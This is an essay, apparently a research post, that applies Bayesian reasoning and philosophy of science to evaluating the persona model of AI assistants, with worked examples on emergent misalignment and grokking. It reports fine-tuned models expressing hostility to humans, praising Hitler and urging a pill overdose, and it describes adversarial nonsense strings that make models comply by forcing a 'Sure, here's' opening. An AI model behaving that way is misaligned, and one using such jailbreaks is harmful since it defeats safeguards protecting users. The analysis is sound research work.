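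Failing to find such a feature would be weaker evidence. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training. If so, researchers using current tools would find human-like characters more readily than unfamiliar goals, whether or not such goals exist. The small share of features specific to post-trained models is a sensible place to look for such goals.

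## Whether surprising behaviour should lower support for an explanation

Researchers often add a hidden mechanism to an explanation because a network's behaviour has surprised them. Whether the surprise justifies the addition depends on what "surprising" means. It can mean that the researchers did not expect the behaviour, that one particular explanation makes it improbable, or that every explanation anyone has considered makes it improbable.

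A researcher's surprise is a fact about the researcher. It counts against an explanation only if the researcher's expectations came from that explanation.

We can conclude little from a result's low probability under one explanation until we compare it with the probability under a rival, because any detailed result is improbable. If a model chooses between A and B by a fair coin flip, the most likely number of As in 100 trials is 50, and even that has a probability of only 8%. Getting 50 As would be no reason to reject the chance explanation. By Bayes' theorem, a result changes the relative support for two explanations only through the ratio of their likelihoods. If the result has a probability of one in a million under both, the odds between them do not change.

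### A model that picks A 90 times in 100

In the earlier example, a language model choosing between two equally good options picked A 60 times out of 100, and the data supported chance and a bias of unknown strength almost equally. Suppose the model had picked A 90 times instead.

| Explanation | Probability of exactly 90 As | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.4 in 10¹⁷ | 56 |
| Bias of unknown strength, towards either label | 1 in 101 | 6.7 |
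| Bias of unknown strength, towards A | about 2 in 101 | 5.7 |
| Bias of 90%, named beforehand | 0.13 | 2.9 |

The bias of unknown strength now beats chance by about 700 trillion to 1. Its marginal likelihood already includes the penalty for its fitted parameter, and that penalty is tiny compared with the improvement in fit. It is therefore a weak objection to an explanation that it has a tunable constant, if the rival without one fits the data this badly.

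The explanation that predicted 90% beforehand beats the tunable one by about 13 to 1, because it assigned little probability to results that did not happen. But if the model had picked A 75 times, the tunable explanation would have won by about 1,100 to 1.

### When every explanation on the list does badly

Suppose the researcher had considered only chance and a bias of exactly 60%. The result favours the 60% bias over chance by 1.4 million to 1, so a researcher who trusted the ratio alone would be nearly certain of the bias. Yet under a 60% bias, the probability of getting 90 As is only about 2 in 100 billion. Someone who knew nothing and treated all 101 possible counts as equally likely would have predicted the result far better, giving it a probability of 1 in 101.

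The remedy is to reserve some probability for an explanation nobody has thought of. If the researcher had reserved one part in a million for "some other bias", with each possible count having a probability of 1 in 101 under that option, it would now be about 500 times as probable as the 60% bias.

Surprising behaviour sometimes leaves the odds between the listed explanations unchanged. Suppose the model picked A in the first 90 trials and B in the last ten. All four explanations in the table treat the trials as independent, so under each of them the 17 trillion ways to arrange 90 As and ten Bs are equally likely. The order therefore doesn't change the odds between them, but it strongly favours an explanation missing from the table, that something switched the model's preference partway through. If the switch could have come after any trial and gone in either direction, this explanation gives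 the exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 200, compared with less than 1 in 100 trillion under the 90% bias.

The researcher thought of the switch only after seeing the order, and other orders would have suggested other explanations. If a thousand patterns would have seemed equally striking, dividing the advantage by a thousand is a reasonable correction for the search. The advantage here is about 660 billion to 1, so the correction makes no practical difference.

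Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, argues that scientists mostly establish an explanation by finding evidence against its competitors, and that how well it would explain the facts if true is no evidence that it is true. He adds that this method assumes the right kind of explanation exists, which may be a mistake. A result that is improbable under every candidate explanation is a warning that this assumption has failed.

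### Does it matter who predicted what?

An explanation accommodates a result if its author already knew the result and fitted the explanation to it. It predicts the result if the explanation came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces the argument over whether this difference matters to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought predictions look better only because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it.

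The example of the 90 answers supports Keynes. After the experiment, anyone can say that the bias is 90%, and that claim also gives the result a probability of 0.13. But they would have said 80% or 95% just as readily if the count had been different, so 90% had only a small share of the prior probability. If a study of the network's wiring yielded 90% without using the answers, it would deserve full credit even if it were finished a year later. The date matters only as evidence about whether the number was chosen to fit the answers.

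Some philosophers have gone further and held that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. A researcher draws many tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion among the draws. The hypothesis is built from the data, and the data support it very well. The example depends on the researcher having good reason to accept the general model of the draws, which leaves only the proportion to estimate.

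The philosopher John Worrall builds his account on that condition. He separates a theory's core from the free parameters that the core leaves open. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp using the pattern of bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. On Worrall's view, this pattern supports the wave theory with that particular wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. The core gains support from results that follow from it without special assumptions. If the Earth is a planet that overtakes others, for instance, it follows that planets will sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. Earth-centred astronomy had to add an extra circle to each planet's path to explain this.

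In the running example, though, the exact value of one result sets the strength of the bias, and the same result's distance from 50 supports the core claim that there is a bias. So a result used to fit a constant can still support an explanation. To judge whether it does, the researcher has to ask how probable a result of that general kind was without the mechanism.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, and Annie, who sees all the data before building hers. If both theories are explicit enough for an outsider to calculate their AIC scores, knowing that Penny predicted some of the data adds nothing to the comparison. If the outsider doesn't know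 what the theories say or how they were built, Penny's success can be evidence that she did not overfit.

Most explanations of a language model's character or motives are closer to the second case. Outsiders can read them, but they are written in words, so nobody can count their parameters. A record of successful predictions is the best available substitute for a complexity penalty.

When a prediction fails, supporters of the explanation may try to rescue it. Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and auxiliary claims that they adjust when predictions fail. He counted an adjustment as progress if it predicted a new fact, and as a real success if that prediction was confirmed. Chemists once believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some materials gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory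 proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which contradicted what they knew about matter. Wolfgang Pauli's neutrino also began as a rescue, but it led to new predictions, and physicists detected it in 1956.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the suspicion of convenient adjustments as a formula. They call an explanation *E* hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

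hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

This means that every small edit, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols, lowers the score.

Suppose the explanation is that the model picks A with 90% probability on every trial, and it is scored on the exact sequence of 100 answers, ten of which are B. Changing 90% to 80% leaves the explanation equally long but lowers the log accuracy by 5.3 bits. Adding an exception, such as "but it picks B on trial 17", removes the 3.3 bits of surprise in that answer but adds 6.6 bits of length to specify which trial. Both edits lower the score. If the ten Bs all came at the end, however, adding "it switches to B after trial 90" would remove at least 33 bits of surprise and add only about 7 bits of length. The revised explanation would then score higher than the original, which would give the researcher reason to adopt it.

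A weakness of this criterion is that a false or partial explanation can be hard to vary because correcting or completing it requires a large change. In ARC's logic circuit, for example, half of the correct explanation saved almost nothing without the other half.

The accuracy term in the formula is the probability of data that the researcher has already used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe the idea in terms of success on new data, but the score does not depend on whether anybody predicted the data in advance. Only the complexity term discourages explanations made up in hindsight, and explanations written in ordinary language have no agreed measure of complexity. For those, a researcher can apply a practical version of the test by imagining the opposite result and seeing how much of the explanation would have to change.

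### Was emergent misalignment predicted?

The persona selection model explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character that training has led the network to simulate. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit produces bad behaviour in general, is one of the main pieces of evidence for it. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. It expressed hostility to humans and admiration for Hitler, and advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills.

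According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on an example strengthens the kind of character that would have produced it. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than a competent assistant to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code strengthens those traits across all of the model's behaviour.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers to check whether they expected the result. According to Evans's description, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), researchers who did not know the outcome read a long list of possible experiments and results that included the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that Evans cited the survey in reply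 to people on social media who said they had expected the result all along. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

The survey is good evidence against the hindsight claim that the result was expected, because it recorded researchers' expectations before the result was public. But it measured their surprise, not what any particular explanation implied. The idea that language models simulate characters dates from 2022 or earlier, and Marks and colleagues do not claim that it is original. If it had clearly implied emergent misalignment, somebody could have said so before 2025. The result therefore counts as accommodated rather than predicted, although the core idea was not designed to fit it.

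Worrall would still ask whether the result follows from the core with natural assumptions or only with tailored ones. A reader of the article by Marks and colleagues argued that the opposite result would have fitted equally well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that it had learned to simulate a careless programmer. Under the hard-to-vary criterion, the problem is that replacing "malicious" with "careless" reverses the prediction without weakening the explanation.

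One of the authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file without being asked to. The author also said that only an increase over the original model's rate of bad behaviour matters, however rare malicious programmers are. The critic was not persuaded about the code but conceded that a related experiment was harder to explain both ways. In that experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance saying that the United States has 38 states.

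Suppose that, under the persona model, fine-tuning works exactly like Bayesian updating, a view that Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong. Suppose also that a malicious character would be five times as likely as a careless one to write a given insecure answer. Ten such examples would then multiply the odds of malice over carelessness by nearly ten million, so the rarity of malicious programmers would soon stop mattering. This answers much of the critic's argument, provided the factor of five is right.

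But a third character, who sabotages code and is otherwise pleasant, would write the same examples with the same probability as the character who is malicious everywhere, so no amount of insecure code can change the odds between the two. A 20% rate of misaligned answers would follow if the pleasant saboteur had initially been four times as common as the malicious character, and a 2% rate if it had been 49 times as common. Nobody measured that ratio beforehand, so it acts as a fitted parameter. At best, the persona model predicted the direction of the change but not its size, like the explanation that the model is biased towards A by an unknown amount.

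How far emergent misalignment supports the persona model also depends on the rival explanations. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, suggested that training rewards malice in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues have argued that broad misalignment is easier for a network to learn than the narrow kind. Neither explanation requires a character, and both predict that the bad behaviour will spread. Fewer rivals can explain what happens when the code stays the same but its meaning changes. When the user's prompt asks for insecure code, training on the same answers does not make the model broadly misaligned. An explanation based only on the content of the code would wrongly predict that it does. The persona model accounts for the result without a new assumption, because supplying what a user asked for is no sign of malice. Evans's explanation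 can too, since code written on request is not malicious behaviour.

### Experiments since the persona model appeared

Later experiments have produced several results that no one expected from the persona model. *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on preferences with no malicious content. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9%), and after training on scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 were (4.5%). An earlier study of insecure code had found a rate of 4.0%. A supporter could try to rescue the persona model by saying that people with odd or crude tastes tend to be hostile in other ways. Researchers could test this claim by checking whether those traits occur together in the pretraining text.

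Ordinary fine-tuning may account for part of the effect. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of one model, Qwen3, from 93 to 61 out of 100. Training on secure code lowered it to 82, a drop about a third as large, even though a character who writes good code should not become less aligned. The two GPT models showed no such drop after training on secure code.

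Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the network's general ability to represent characters. They asked each model to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morals on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme scores in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, by 75% on average after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall. The more extreme answers are a new fact that a change in the Assistant's character alone would not imply, since the models were playing other people. The loss of consistency is weaker evidence, because most of it also appeared in the control model trained on secure code.

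Li and colleagues found that an input's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. Models that researchers merely told to play an evil character showed a different relationship, which counts against the explanation that fine-tuning causes a general switch to an evil persona.

Other critics question how much there is to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the effect. Once the lengths matched, researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. An explanation based on character should therefore predict which behaviours change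 rather than the overall rate, since a sarcastic person and a saboteur misbehave in different ways. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can fully explain the model's behaviour.

Some results fit the persona model without adding much support for it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in pretrained models and their post-trained versions, and calls this "precisely" what the persona model predicts. But a pretrained model needs to represent emotions to predict stories, so even someone who believed in a hidden alien agent would expect the same result, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to one.

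Marks and colleagues cite a clearer success for the persona model from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text makes the finished assistant behave better, as the model suggests. Yet all four models the paper tested, including those with the best starting behaviour, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. The persona model could have explained either this result or its opposite. Good role models might have offered some protection, but on the Bayesian picture a few dozen harmful examples could outweigh almost any starting preference. Neither outcome would therefore have changed support for the persona model much.

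### Limited ability and bugs

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that do not look like how any character would behave. Capable models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned correctly that this was true, answered that it was false, then apologised and corrected its answer. Researchers can also find strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it is hard to believe that a model predicts its character will be more helpful to people who type nonsense.

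Their defence compares the network to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Neither possibility is evidence against the claim that the author is writing a character, but it would be if the number served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. They attribute the strange mistakes to the network's limited ability, and the nonsense strings to "bugs" that impair its portrayal of the Assistant, much as being drunk would impair an author's writing.

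This defence adds a complexity penalty, which we can estimate by treating the rate of bugs as a fitted parameter. Suppose a strict persona model predicts that 1% of answers will be bugs, meaning answers unlike anything a person would say, while a relaxed version allows any rate from 0 to 100%. A test of 100 answers then gives these odds.

| Answers unlike a person's | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | Strict version, by 37 to 1 |
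| 3 of 100 | Strict version, by 6 to 1 |
| 20 of 100 | Relaxed version, overwhelmingly |

If supporters of the persona model can attribute any surprising behaviour to a bug, the model gains less support from the tests it would otherwise do well on. It loses less support if they say in advance when bugs will occur.

How well they can do this differs among the three kinds of behaviour. Limited ability is a reasonable explanation of the mistake about 9.11. If the network cannot compare the two numbers, it should also fail when it writes in the voice of a mathematician or continues a textbook. If it succeeds in those cases and fails only as the Assistant, limited ability is the wrong explanation.

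The contradiction about 3 + 5 is harder to explain this way, because the model had already worked out the right answer. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A simpler possibility is that post-training left a habit of starting such answers with "no", independent of any character. If so, the habit should persist when the prompt makes clear that the question is not a trick.

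Attackers choose the nonsense strings to make the reply begin with words such as "Sure, here's". A consistent character would carry on helping after that opening, and researchers already knew that writing those first words for the model has the same effect. The defence therefore has to blame a bug for only the first few words. The bugs cannot all be peculiar to one network, though, because some strings that researchers found using open models also worked on commercial ones.

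Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very different from that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training data would count against their model. They also say that the model need not be a complete account, that the Assistant need not be one consistent character, and that networks sometimes drop the character altogether. These qualifications are honest, but each removes a possible counterexample. Comparing weaker and stronger networks would make the test sharper, because mistakes that come from limited ability should become rarer as networks improve. If an inhuman behaviour instead became more common and more effective, and served some consistent end, that would be strong evidence against the view that the Assistant's character is the only source of goals.

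### Grokking, where the explanation came first

Research on a phenomenon called grokking includes an example of a successful prediction. For example, a small network learns to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours from a sample of the possible sums. It soon gets every training example right but does badly on the rest. If training continues long enough, it suddenly gets nearly all the remaining sums right. This delayed generalisation surprised researchers when they first reported it, and several explanations followed.

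In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation based on circuit efficiency. The network can memorise the training examples or learn a general method. It learns to memorise sooner, but the general method is more efficient because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, gradually shifts the network from memorising to the general method.

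So far, this explanation only accounts for behaviour that was already known. But memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas a general method works equally well for any number of examples. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data at which memorising and the general method are equally efficient, and two further behaviours should follow from this.

- **Ungrokking.** If a network has already generalised and training continues on a sample below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient option, and the network should lose its ability to generalise.
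- **Semi-grokking.** If the sample is close to the critical size, neither option has much advantage, and the network may generalise late and only partly.

Varma and colleagues looked for both behaviours and found them. In the ungrokking experiments, accuracy on unseen sums fell sharply once the sample was below a certain size. The strength of the weight decay had little effect on this threshold, as the explanation implied, because both strong and weak weight decay favour the more efficient circuit.

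Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking. Researchers already knew that networks can lose old abilities when trained on new data, so a fall in accuracy was not very improbable without the new explanation. But the smaller sample contained no new data, and ordinary forgetting gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Semi-grokking was a less definite prediction, since two equally efficient circuits could end up in almost any proportion. The explanation also had a fitted parameter, because the critical size had to be found by experiment, but it predicted that a threshold would exist whatever that size turned out to be.

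The explanation was still incomplete, even though these predictions succeeded. Later in 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a simple two-layer network with no weight decay or similar pressure. They attributed it to the network switching from adjusting the output of nearly fixed features to learning new features. In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that, without such pressure, rounding errors in calculating probabilities can stop a network from learning before it generalises. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without weight decay.

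These findings show that differences in efficiency under weight decay are not necessary for grokking. The evidence from ungrokking still supports the circuit-efficiency account, because neither rival was designed to explain a threshold that depends on the amount of data. The account could be correct for networks trained with weight decay but not apply to others. A successful prediction supports the parts of an explanation that produced it. In this case, those parts are the competition between circuits and the claim that memorising more data takes larger weights.

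Supporters of the persona model could attempt something similar. Its main weakness with emergent misalignment was that somebody had to decide, after the result, which characters write insecure code. Researchers could instead use the pretrained network to make a prediction in advance. They would show it a few dozen examples from a new narrow dataset, follow them with unrelated questions, and record which behaviours appear and how often. They would publish that profile before fine-tuning a model on the dataset. If fine-tuning mainly selects a character that the network can already simulate, the two profiles should be similar, with no constant left to adjust. A failed prediction would be much harder to blame on a bug, because the same network would have produced both profiles. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) takes a related approach, using the similarity of the original network's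 internal representations to test whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising given that network.
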